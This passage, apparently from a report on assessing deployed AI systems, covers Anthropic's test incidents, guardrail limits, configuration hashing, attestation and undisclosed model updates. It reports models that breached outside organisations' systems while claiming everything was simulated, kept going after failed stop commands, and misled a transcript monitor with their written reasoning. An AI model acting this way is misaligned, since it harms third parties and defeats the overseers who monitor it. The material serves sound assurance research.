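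The other models reasoned differently. Opus 4.7 acknowledged the company was real but assumed the exercise gave it permission. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, and later recognised a real company's name and stopped. Anthropic presented this last case as encouraging in July, but when researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time.

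Anthropic's diagnosis changed between the two reports. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that everything was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis, and it also identified biased reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task as faults in the models. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems but not why they carried on, so an assessor who finds one cause should keep looking for others.

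The fourth incident also involved a stop command that did not work. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times and also went on to break into an outside system. A working command might have prevented the break-in. When researchers gave the internal research model a working stop command and told it that stopping would carry no penalty, it ended the task in every rerun, within four turns of its target going offline.

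Instructions were unreliable too. Researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

Anthropic also tested whether the software that reviews its models' transcripts would have caught the incidents. One AI monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. On paper, a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions sounds better than one that reads only the actions. Jurkovic and colleagues could not have run this comparison themselves, because they based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk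 report.

A reviewer who read only the test plan would have seen that the environment had no internet access and that the targets were fictional. They would naturally have concluded that the tests could not harm anyone outside and that running the models without safeguards was acceptable. Anthropic's July report lists checks that could have exposed the fault, including validating every path to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live, and reading the network logs more thoroughly. The simplest check would have been to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before starting a model.

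Earlier behavioural testing had missed the models' part in this. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. After the incidents, it built a simulated exercise of this kind, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because in every harmful run the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own models, though the company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

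### Vassilev's proof and what follows from it

People could have fixed most of these faults. But Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no fixed set of guardrails would be complete even if everybody did their work perfectly. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which established that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

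Vassilev starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of these prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden ones, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. He treats the guardrails as a checker, C, a program that receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof that it can verify. His theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T about the forbidden prompts such that

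C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, the checker will never confirm this statement, whatever proof it receives.

The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

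A search program could work through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt x, then output x. The program is short because only n grows, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, then a program of 10,020 bits would output x, although the checker had just confirmed that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

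Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The theorem alone does not establish this, because the statements the checker cannot confirm are about the lengths of programs, not whether a prompt breaks the policy. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "ibuprofen" enforces that rule perfectly, for messages of any length, without proving anything about programs. Vassilev also argues that human language is endlessly ambiguous while any set of rules is finite. This is a good reason to expect gaps in filters that judge meaning, but it does not prove mathematically that they exist.

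A perfect guard would block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), for a model that can produce any finite text, such a guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on code that would ever take a harmful action when run is not, because no program can work that out for all code.

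For an undecidable policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce a program that decides the policy, which is impossible. Neither paper proves that a ban on personal dosage advice is undecidable. The chain would have to define such advice precisely before anyone could prove that.

Real systems also have length limits, which weaken the result in theory more than in practice. With a limit of 1,000 characters and 100 possible characters, the assistant has about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. Amer and colleagues point out that when outputs have limited length, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but nobody could write this one down. Vassilev extends his theorem to systems with finite prompts and adds that Earth does not have enough resources to test every prompt that fits into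 a modern model.

Guardrails can still be useful despite this. A guardrail can have infinitely many possible errors and still have a very low error rate, because nearly all of those errors may concern texts that no one will ever write. Amer and colleagues show this with a simple example. Suppose a finite set of replies makes up 99.9% of what the assistant says. A guard that passes the permitted replies in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden reply through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one reply in 1,000. Nobody could assemble such a set for free conversation, but a pharmacy chain could come close by restricting the assistant to a few hundred answers that pharmacists have approved.

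A low average error rate is less reassuring when some users are trying to cause harm. In Amer and colleagues' formula, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses by an adversary, σ is the adversary's chance of success and λ is the smallest loss from a success. If, for illustration, adversaries account for one use in 1,000, succeed half the time and cause at least £10,000 of loss with each success, the expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £5 per use, however well the guardrail works for everyone else.

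An assessor should therefore reject a promise that the assistant will never give personal dosage advice, unless the chain has restricted the assistant's answers in some such way. Amer and colleagues recommend instead stating a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and a given adversary. In NIST's announcement of June 2026, Vassilev advises operators to keep searching for new weaknesses, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when one fails, so that finding a weakness takes more resources than attackers have.

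A guardrail that bans named actions can work every time if the software enforcing it sees every action a program is about to take and can stop each one. If the pharmacy assistant could place orders, such software could block every order for a prescription medicine, whatever the customer had written. Cutting off a test environment from the internet is the same kind of restriction, so the guardrail that failed in Anthropic's tests could have worked every time. It failed because somebody had left a connection open.

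### The case for design review

Despite these failures, assessors still have reason to review the documents before testing, because document review can find faults without putting anyone at risk. In Anthropic's case, the tests themselves caused harm, because the models were already inside other organisations' systems by the time their behaviour revealed the open connection. A reviewer could have found that fault beforehand in a configuration file. Similarly, before the first customer called the pharmacy chain's telephone line, a reviewer could notice that the contractor's plan lacked the filters.

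Some events are also too rare to test for. Suppose the gateway is overloaded while the duty pharmacist's phone is off, and this affects one message in 100,000. A tester would need to send about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A reviewer can read the procedure, assume that both have failed, and work out in an afternoon whether a customer who has taken an overdose would still get help, which nobody could ethically test with a real customer.

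Design review can sometimes support a conclusion about every possible input, which no number of tests can do. If the pharmacy assistant's software contains no way to place an order, a reviewer who has read all of it can conclude that no message will make the assistant place one. This conclusion depends on the chain running the same software that the reviewer read.

Even a review of Anthropic's test plan could have been useful if the reviewer had asked what would happen if the isolation failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The models had no cyber safeguards and no instructions about which systems to leave alone, and Anthropic mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended. A reviewer could have learned all this from documents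 and interviews and objected to the plan without knowing that the connection was open.

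## Tying an assessment to a fixed configuration

The reviewer concluded that no message can make the pharmacy assistant place an order. That conclusion would stop holding if an update the following week added an ordering function. Similarly, a failure rate of 2% measured with the input filter at 0.80 may not hold at 0.85. If the report calls its subject only "the pharmacy chain's assistant", a reader in September cannot tell whether the assistant on the website is the one the assessor examined in March.

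Naming the model in an assessment report does not identify the configuration that was assessed. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish a model, which stays the same until its developer retrains it, from a configured deployment of that model, which has its own system prompt, tools and credentials. These can all change while the model stays the same. They also point out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, does not guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. An assessment report has the same weakness unless the assessor ties it to something a later reader can check.

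### What the configuration record holds

The assessor first collects everything that can change the assessed behaviour into one set of files, the configuration record. At the pharmacy chain, this record would have eight components.

| Component | What the record holds | A change it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The developer's exact name for the model, with its date, and settings such as reply length | A switch to a newer model |
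| System prompt | The full text | A new paragraph about the leaflet |
| Rules | Every rule that software enforces outside the model | Removal of the overdose rule |
| Filters | Supplier, version, threshold, running order, and whether each filter blocks or only logs | 0.80 becoming 0.85 |
| Tools and permissions | Every action the assistant can take, and on whose authority | A new function for placing orders |
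| Routing | Every route from a customer to the model, and what happens when the gateway is slow | The telephone line added in May |
| Logging | What the software keeps, and for how long | Conversations deleted after a day |
| Escalation procedure | The written steps, the ten-minute limit and the backup contact | A limit of thirty minutes |

The assessor also has to decide what to leave out of the record. If it included the pharmacists' rota, it would change every week and nobody would pay attention to the changes. It is better to record the requirement that every shift has a named pharmacist, and to check the rota separately.

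*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that makes this choice with a fixed list of fields for each AI agent, including the system prompt, the model, permitted and forbidden tools, and the intended level of human involvement. The list leaves out counters and timestamps so that the record changes only when the agent does. Publishing the list lets an auditor see what the software monitors and what it doesn't. None of the field names refers to a filter threshold or a route, so a chain that adopted the list unchanged could miss two of the changes in the table. The paper also gives the number of fields as 18 but names 19. An assessor would need to know which is right, because one extra field changes every later result.

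### From files to a signed value

A hash is a short value that a program computes from the exact contents of a file. Two files that mean the same can have different hashes if, for example, one writes the threshold as 0.80 and the other as 0.8, or if they list the same settings in a different order. The assessor therefore puts the record into a standard form before computing the hash. Quadri's software uses a published standard, RFC 8785, which fixes the order of the fields, removes optional spaces and writes each number in only one way. It does not change the text inside a field, so an extra space in the system prompt still changes the hash, as it should, because a model can respond differently to small changes in its instructions.

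Next, the assessor hashes each component separately. A common choice is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters. Its designers intended that nobody could find two files with the same value in practice, or work back from a value to the file. The assessor then lists the eight component hashes, c1 to c8, in a fixed order and hashes the list:

H1 = SHA-256(c1, c2, …, c8)

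H1 is the hash of the list of eight component hashes, so it identifies the whole record in one line of a report. If an insurer wants to check the escalation procedure, the chain can supply that file and the list without revealing its system prompt. The insurer hashes the file and finds the result in the list, then hashes the list and checks that it matches the H1 in the report.

Hashing hides a long system prompt well, but not a short setting, because a short setting has few possible values. A threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01, for example, has only 101. Anyone who knew the rest of the filter's settings could hash all 101 versions and find the match. To prevent this, the chain can add a long random string to each component before hashing it, and store the string with the files.

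The assessor then signs H1 and the date with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the assessor signed this value and that nobody has altered it since. The date still depends on the assessor's honesty unless an independent timestamping service or a public log also records it. Quadri's software records when the operator reports that each version changed and when the database stored the change. A large gap between the two times can result from a slow system, a wrong clock or backdating.

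How far an outsider can rely on the record also depends on who holds the keys. In Quadri's system, the same key creates the event log's entries and verifies the log, so an operator who holds it could write a false history. Quadri acknowledges this and leaves independent timestamping for a later version. An external assessor should sign H1 personally instead of relying on a log that the chain controls.

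The report includes H1, the date, the signature, the names of the hash function and the standard form, and the list of components. Somebody also has to keep the files, because they cannot be recovered from the hash. To check the system later, an assessor exports the same components, repeats the steps and compares the new value with H1.

### When the threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.85

Suppose the assessor signs H1 on 14 March. The pharmacists are tired of false alerts, so on 2 June the digital team raises the input filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The assessor returns on 1 July, repeats the calculation and gets H2.

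| Part of the record | 14 March | 1 July | Comparison of hashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters | Input threshold 0.80 | Input threshold 0.85 | Different |
| Each of the other seven components | As assessed | As assessed | Same |
| Whole record | H1 | H2 | Different |

The last row shows the assessor that something has changed, and the first row shows where to look. Without the component hashes, the assessor would have to search all eight files. The two hash values do not show how big the change was, because a change of 0.05 alters a hash as thoroughly as replacing the entire assistant would.

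The assessor then opens the March and July versions of the filter settings and finds that only one number differs. Quadri's software automates this step. It looks up the stored definition for the old hash, compares it with the current one and reports which field changed.

A customer's message that scores 0.83 would have set off an alert in March. In July the input filter passes it to the model, and no pharmacist is alerted unless the output filter blocks the reply. The filter still blocks the parent's message, at 0.91, and lets through the message from the man with the bad back, at 0.74, in both months. The assessor cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the new threshold matters enough to repeat the tests, because an extra comma in the escalation procedure would also have changed H1.

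Occasional checks can miss a temporary change. If the digital team had raised the threshold on a Friday evening and lowered it on Monday, the July calculation would have produced H1. Quadri's software handles this by never deleting history, so restoring an old setting adds a new entry and keeps the entry for the temporary change.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes checking much more often. An organisation would keep a registry of approved system prompts, and software would compare the registered hash with the hash of the prompt in use every time the agent runs. A mismatch would suspend the agent until someone had reviewed the change. The pharmacy chain could accept a suspension, since customers would still see the fixed text with the telephone number. But a check on the system prompt alone would not have detected the move to 0.85, so the chain would need to include the filter settings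 in the check too.

### What a match leaves open

If the July calculation gives H1 again, the files in the record are the same as in March, but the website may not be using them. An employee could, without meaning to deceive anyone, export the settings from a folder of approved files while the server runs a different copy.

A match also does not improve the design. If the chain had no rule for overdoses in March, H1 will continue to match as long as that rule is missing.

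Another gap is that the record contains only the name of the model, which the chain rents. The developer could replace what runs under that name without altering any of the chain's files. Quadri lists this among the changes that hashing a definition cannot detect, along with tools that return different data and revised collections of reference documents. For instance, if the assistant looks up medicine leaflets, a new leaflet can change its answers while the record stays the same. The chain could hash the leaflets too, but it would need the developer's help to hash the model.

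Staff can also change their habits, and only records of what people did can reveal this. The procedure might still require a pharmacist to read every alert within ten minutes, even though the night shift has been closing alerts unread since April. Quadri's software compares the level of human involvement an operator declares with the level the software records in practice. If an agent is supposed to share decisions with people but acts alone 90% of the time, that would count as a failure of oversight, even if the hash matched.

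### Attestation of the running software

Attestation lets an assessor check that the software in use matches the recorded files. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter from outside. When software loads into the enclave, the hardware hashes it. An assessor can then send the enclave a random number and get back a signed statement containing that hash and the same number.

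The assessor checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's public key, so a statement made up by the operator would fail. The random number shows that the statement is not a copy of an earlier one. The assessor then compares the hash with the expected one, which somebody must have computed from the software that the reviewer read. Attestation therefore adds to the configuration record but cannot replace it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the enclave's design, the list of expected values and the manufacturer's own attestation service. If the list is out of date, a legitimate update will look like tampering.

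The pharmacy chain could run its gateway in an enclave, with the system prompt and filter settings inside. The hardware hashes what it loads at the start, so if the gateway read the filter threshold from a separate file afterwards, somebody could change it from 0.80 to 0.85 without changing the attestation. The chain can prevent this by building the threshold into the software that the hardware hashes, or by having the gateway hash the file and include the result in the signed statement.

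### The Attestable Audits prototype

An enclave can also run the test itself. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, private, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because the developer could train the model to pass them.

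Their protocol has three steps. In the first, which the developer can skip, an enclave compresses the model into a smaller version and publishes signed hashes of both. For the audit, the developer and the auditor each check a new enclave's attestation, then encrypt their files so that only that enclave can open them. The enclave runs the auditor's test on the model and publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions.

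In the last step, when people use the model, an enclave loads it and shuts down if its hash does not match the audited model's. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the user's question and the answer. A customer could in principle check that a particular answer came from the model that passed the audit, which a hash printed in a report cannot establish.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. They used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and sent the model 500 prompts from each of three public tests: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, conversations that may provoke toxic replies, and requests for summaries. For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor (GPU),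 the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct multiple-choice answers | Toxic replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Most of the difference comes from doing without a GPU, which these enclaves could not use. Ordinary processors outside an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12), and the enclave roughly doubled that cost because it required a larger machine. The paper gives 21.7 as its headline figure for the prototype, but that figure excludes the added cost of the enclave.

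For a test as large as the pharmacy chain's, the enclave would be affordable but slow. Suppose the tester collects 2,500 replies of 200 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens. At these prices, the enclave would cost about $29 and take just over three days, while the GPU would cost about 60 cents and take about 41 minutes.

The lower score on multiple-choice questions comes mainly from the compressed model and its shorter input limit, and hardly at all from the enclave. It also exposes a weakness in the preparation step. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed model and offer users the full one, with the signed hashes as evidence that the compressed model is a valid approximation. But the hashes prove only that one model was derived from the other. Testing is needed to show whether they behave alike, and a score difference of several percentage points is a reason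 to audit the version that people will use.

Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each reader decide which attestation to believe, but it would also put the secret files in more places, and a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak them. Even with perfect hardware, a weak set of questions would produce just as valid an attestation as a rigorous one.

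### Cheaper hardware and attested guardrails

Schnabl and colleagues expected that using GPUs might bring the overhead down to a factor of five, and later measurements are much lower. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU that both support protected computing. Its system signs the hashes of the model, the test data and the result. In evaluations of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this work took between 0.4% and 11% of the total time. A single reply with proof took 43 seconds instead of 15, because the system first had to hash the whole model. In a session of 50 prompts, the overhead fell to about 11%.

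Those figures leave out the slowdown from the protected mode itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured it in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by switching the mode on and off on one machine. The mode reduced the speed at which models answered by about 1 to 3% in well-configured systems, but the reduction could be 30 to 40% with standard, unadjusted software. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which gives them an interest in a low number, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also reports small slowdowns of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Chantasantitam and colleagues tested whether the hardware resists physical attacks.

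Low costs don't help if the company that runs the model won't cooperate. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and found that fifteen already use commercial technology that is in production. But that readiness assumes the deployer cooperates. An uncooperative deployer could subvert attestation or lie about which model is running, and Ansari lists both as threats. The pharmacy chain could attest its own gateway, but to attest the rented model it would need the developer to run that model in protected hardware and share the signed statements.

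In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system close to what the chain would need. They put an open-source guardrail in an Amazon enclave together with an AI agent that called an outside model, GPT-5.1, over the internet. A user can request a signed statement that the guardrail ran before a particular reply. Anyone can read the enclave's software to see which outside services it contacts, but the user still has to decide whether to trust them.

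To test the system, Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. With the enclave, guardrail checks and replies took 25 to 38% longer, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The enclave also required a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but only about $140 a month, which a pharmacy chain could easily afford.

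A proof that a guardrail ran is little evidence that it works well. In the same experiment, one of the guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so it could run before every reply, with a valid signature each time, and still miss nearly half of what it should stop. A dishonest developer could also study the published guardrail and look for ways round it. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. At the pharmacy chain, the attestations would also omit messages on the telephone line, which never reach the gateway.

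### The fields of a watermark certificate

A hash identifies the system but not the conditions under which the assessor's findings apply. The certificate that Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) propose for watermark detectors in *Watermarking* is a good model for a record that includes both. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI provider adds to its model's word choices with a secret key, so that a detector can later recognise the text. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output detectably, as far as technically feasible. Under the proposal, providers would publish a certificate for each detector before it goes into use, though the certificate would have no official status under EU law. Its nine fields carry over easily to the pharmacy assistant.

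| Field | In the proposed certificate | A counterpart at the pharmacy chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System identity | Versions of the model, the detector and other software; policy for changing the key | H1 and the eight component hashes |
| Population | Languages, subjects, text lengths and exclusions | Typed messages in English on the website |
| Labels | How testers knew which texts had the watermark | The written definition of "gives a dose" |
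| Quality | Effects of the watermark on the text and on speed | Harmless questions wrongly blocked |
| Robustness | Error rates after named kinds of editing | Failure rates with spelling mistakes and in long conversations |
| Calibration | Number of examples, error limits, hashes and a validity date | The data behind the choice of 0.80 |
| Interoperability | How authorised outsiders can use the detector | How a tester gets access to a private copy |
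| Security and abuse | Who holds the key, and tests for misuse | Who can change the threshold |
| Monitoring | Warning limits, review dates and version history | The date of the next check and a log of changes |

The certificate must also include negative findings and the kinds of text for which the detector has not been shown to work. A material change to the model, the detector or the calibration creates a new version, so that a provider cannot quote old results for new software.

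Delbianco and colleagues also want every detector result to refer to the certificate. Each signed result would contain a hash of the exact text, the software versions, the time, the conclusion and a note of whether the text falls within the certified conditions. A tester at the pharmacy chain could do the same by storing H1 with each of the 2,500 replies. If the chain changed the threshold halfway through the test, the tester could separate the replies produced before the change from those produced after it.

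The note about certified conditions matters because a matching hash does not show that the inputs resemble those tested. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues set up a detector on unedited text, allowing it to wrongly reject about 10% of watermarked texts. They then gave it watermarked texts in which about 15% of the tokens had been replaced. It wrongly rejected between 80% and 99.8% of them, although the detector was unchanged and any hash of it would still have matched. These figures come from artificial text and may differ for a real detector, but the pharmacy chain could have the same problem. If it sent transcripts of telephone calls through a filter that the assessor had tested only on typed messages, the filter's hash would still match, and only the population field would indicate that the test results might not apply.

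## Detecting changes behind an unchanged model name

Suppose the pharmacy chain moves its threshold back to 0.80, and in September the assessor recalculates the hash of the configuration record and gets H1 again. But the pharmacists say the assistant has started naming doses more often. The record identifies the rented model only by name, so the developer may have changed the model behind that name. The assessor cannot inspect the developer's servers and can only send messages to the service and study the replies.

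*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a "silent update" as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves but that the provider does not disclose. The provider is the company that serves the model, often its developer. It may change the model itself, for example by training it further or by storing its weights less precisely to save money. It may also change the system around the model, such as its own prompts, filters or routing. For example, the developer could remove a filter that the pharmacy chain did not know existed.

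Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI providers on what they make public. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. None gives an outsider a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one the published results describe. The reply includes a model name, but the provider supplies it. Better labels are feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

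Aliases are the riskiest model names for an assessor because the provider can point them at a new version at any time. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while ten documented releases ran under it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested one model name twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. The chain should use a dated version if it can, although a date in the name does not guarantee that the model stays the same.

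### Referential stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define the problem precisely. Let i be a name, such as the one in the chain's record. Let C be the circumstances in which somebody wants to rely on a finding, such as all requests from British customers between March and December. A resolution, r, is whatever leads from the name to a configuration. For a particular request c, r(i; c) is the configuration that answers it. The name has referential stability over C if there is a single configuration s such that

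r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A model name is stable under given circumstances if everyone who uses it under those circumstances reaches the same system. A name can be stable for a week but not for a year, or stable in Britain while customers in Germany reach a version with a different filter.

A claim about the system is bound if the name is stable over C and identifies an actual configuration, and unbound otherwise. "The assistant gave a dose in 2% of tests" may be accurate for March and still be unbound in September, because nobody can use the name to find the system that the assessor tested. If a second tester then measures 4%, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong, the two methods differed or the system changed. A bound claim can still be wrong, for example if the assessor tested a stable system carelessly.

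Ristea and Mavroudis give two examples. One is from April 2025, when ChatGPT users noticed that the model GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

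The other example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025, reports emerged that it could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem. GPT-4o is the better example, because clear version labels would have made Grok's fix easier to check but would not have made the images any less harmful.

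### OpenAI's system fingerprints

OpenAI's older developer interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply. This code is a more detailed label than a model name, and OpenAI says it identifies the configuration behind the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected these codes for six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent requests in batches of 100, always with the same prompt, settings and account, so any variation had to come from OpenAI. They recorded 11,600 codes for each name, or 69,600 in all.

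| Model name requested | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the most consistent name, two replies picked at random from the two months would have different fingerprints at least 81% of the time. If the assessor had stored a fingerprint in March, a mismatch in September would be weak evidence that the model had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint is not a stable reference, even for dated names that developers treat as fixed.

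But a changed fingerprint does not necessarily mean changed behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and it may differ between two types of server that run the same weights and filters and give practically the same answers. Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints but did not compare the replies that came with them.

A separate study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many of the differences are harmless. It monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) and flagged no changes, using a method sensitive enough to detect a single step of extra training in the laboratory. However, the monitoring took place in 2025, before the fingerprint study, and the threshold for flagging a change was high, so the method could have missed small changes.

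The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version and none with the May or November versions, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to the August version. A sudden switch to unfamiliar fingerprints could therefore reveal that an alias had moved to another version. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer interface.

### The same bias audit a year apart

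Finding out whether a model's behaviour changes under a dated name requires running the same test twice. Facchini (2026) did this in *Auditing a Moving Target* with a test of bias in investment decisions. A model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their names, which signalled gender and origin, and in their universities. Facchini made 248,400 requests in total to models from five providers, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

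Facchini distinguishes two ways such an audit can go out of date. In version drift, the model behind the name stays the same but the provider changes how it serves that model, for example by adding a safety filter or altering a default setting. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model itself, as Google did on 8 October 2026 when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

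Only one of the four models in the first round, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name a year later. It is also one of the dated versions in the fingerprint study. Facchini sent it 5,400 requests in each round, using identical prompts. The table gives four of the nine effects measured. Each is the difference between the average amounts for two groups of founders, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary.

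| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite university rather than a less prestigious one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China rather than the United States | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. A joint test of all nine effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur in about 1 in 200 such comparisons.

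The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The 5,400 requests used only 36 founder names, and replies about the same name are not independent. When Facchini treated every request as independent, the fall from 0.47 to 0.37 was statistically significant (p = 0.029 after correcting for nine comparisons). With names as the independent units, p was 0.084 before that correction and 0.585 after it. None of the nine effects, including the disappearance of the advantage for French names, was significant under this stricter test.

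These results are compatible, since several small shifts can be unlikely as a group even when none is convincing alone. But joint tests of this kind can find differences too readily when there are few independent units, and here there are only 36. The October round offers some reassurance, because after five weeks the elite-university effect had moved by only 0.01, about a tenth of its change over the year, and none of the nine effects differed detectably from September. However, the effect for women moved as much in those five weeks as it had in a year. Facchini also developed the hypothesis of drift after collecting the first two rounds, and the 2025 replies do not record which model answered. The study is good evidence that something changed under a dated name, but it cannot show whether the cause was version drift or product drift.

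The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities did better in all 16 runs across the five providers, so a finding that these models favour such founders would have held for the whole 13 months. The figure of 0.47, however, would have been out of date within a year.

Product drift can also move a problem to something the old test doesn't measure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded €30,435 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement in its successor, where that gap fell to €9,403, and missed that the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points.

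Providers' notice periods don't solve this, because they cover only the withdrawal or replacement of a model. A provider could add a filter without giving notice. Facchini found that OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they withdraw a generally available model, and Anthropic promises 60 days. The hosting company Together AI gives two to three weeks, or three days when it redirects a name to another model. Google states no minimum for its stable models. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise and practice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model.

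### Detecting change by repeated probing

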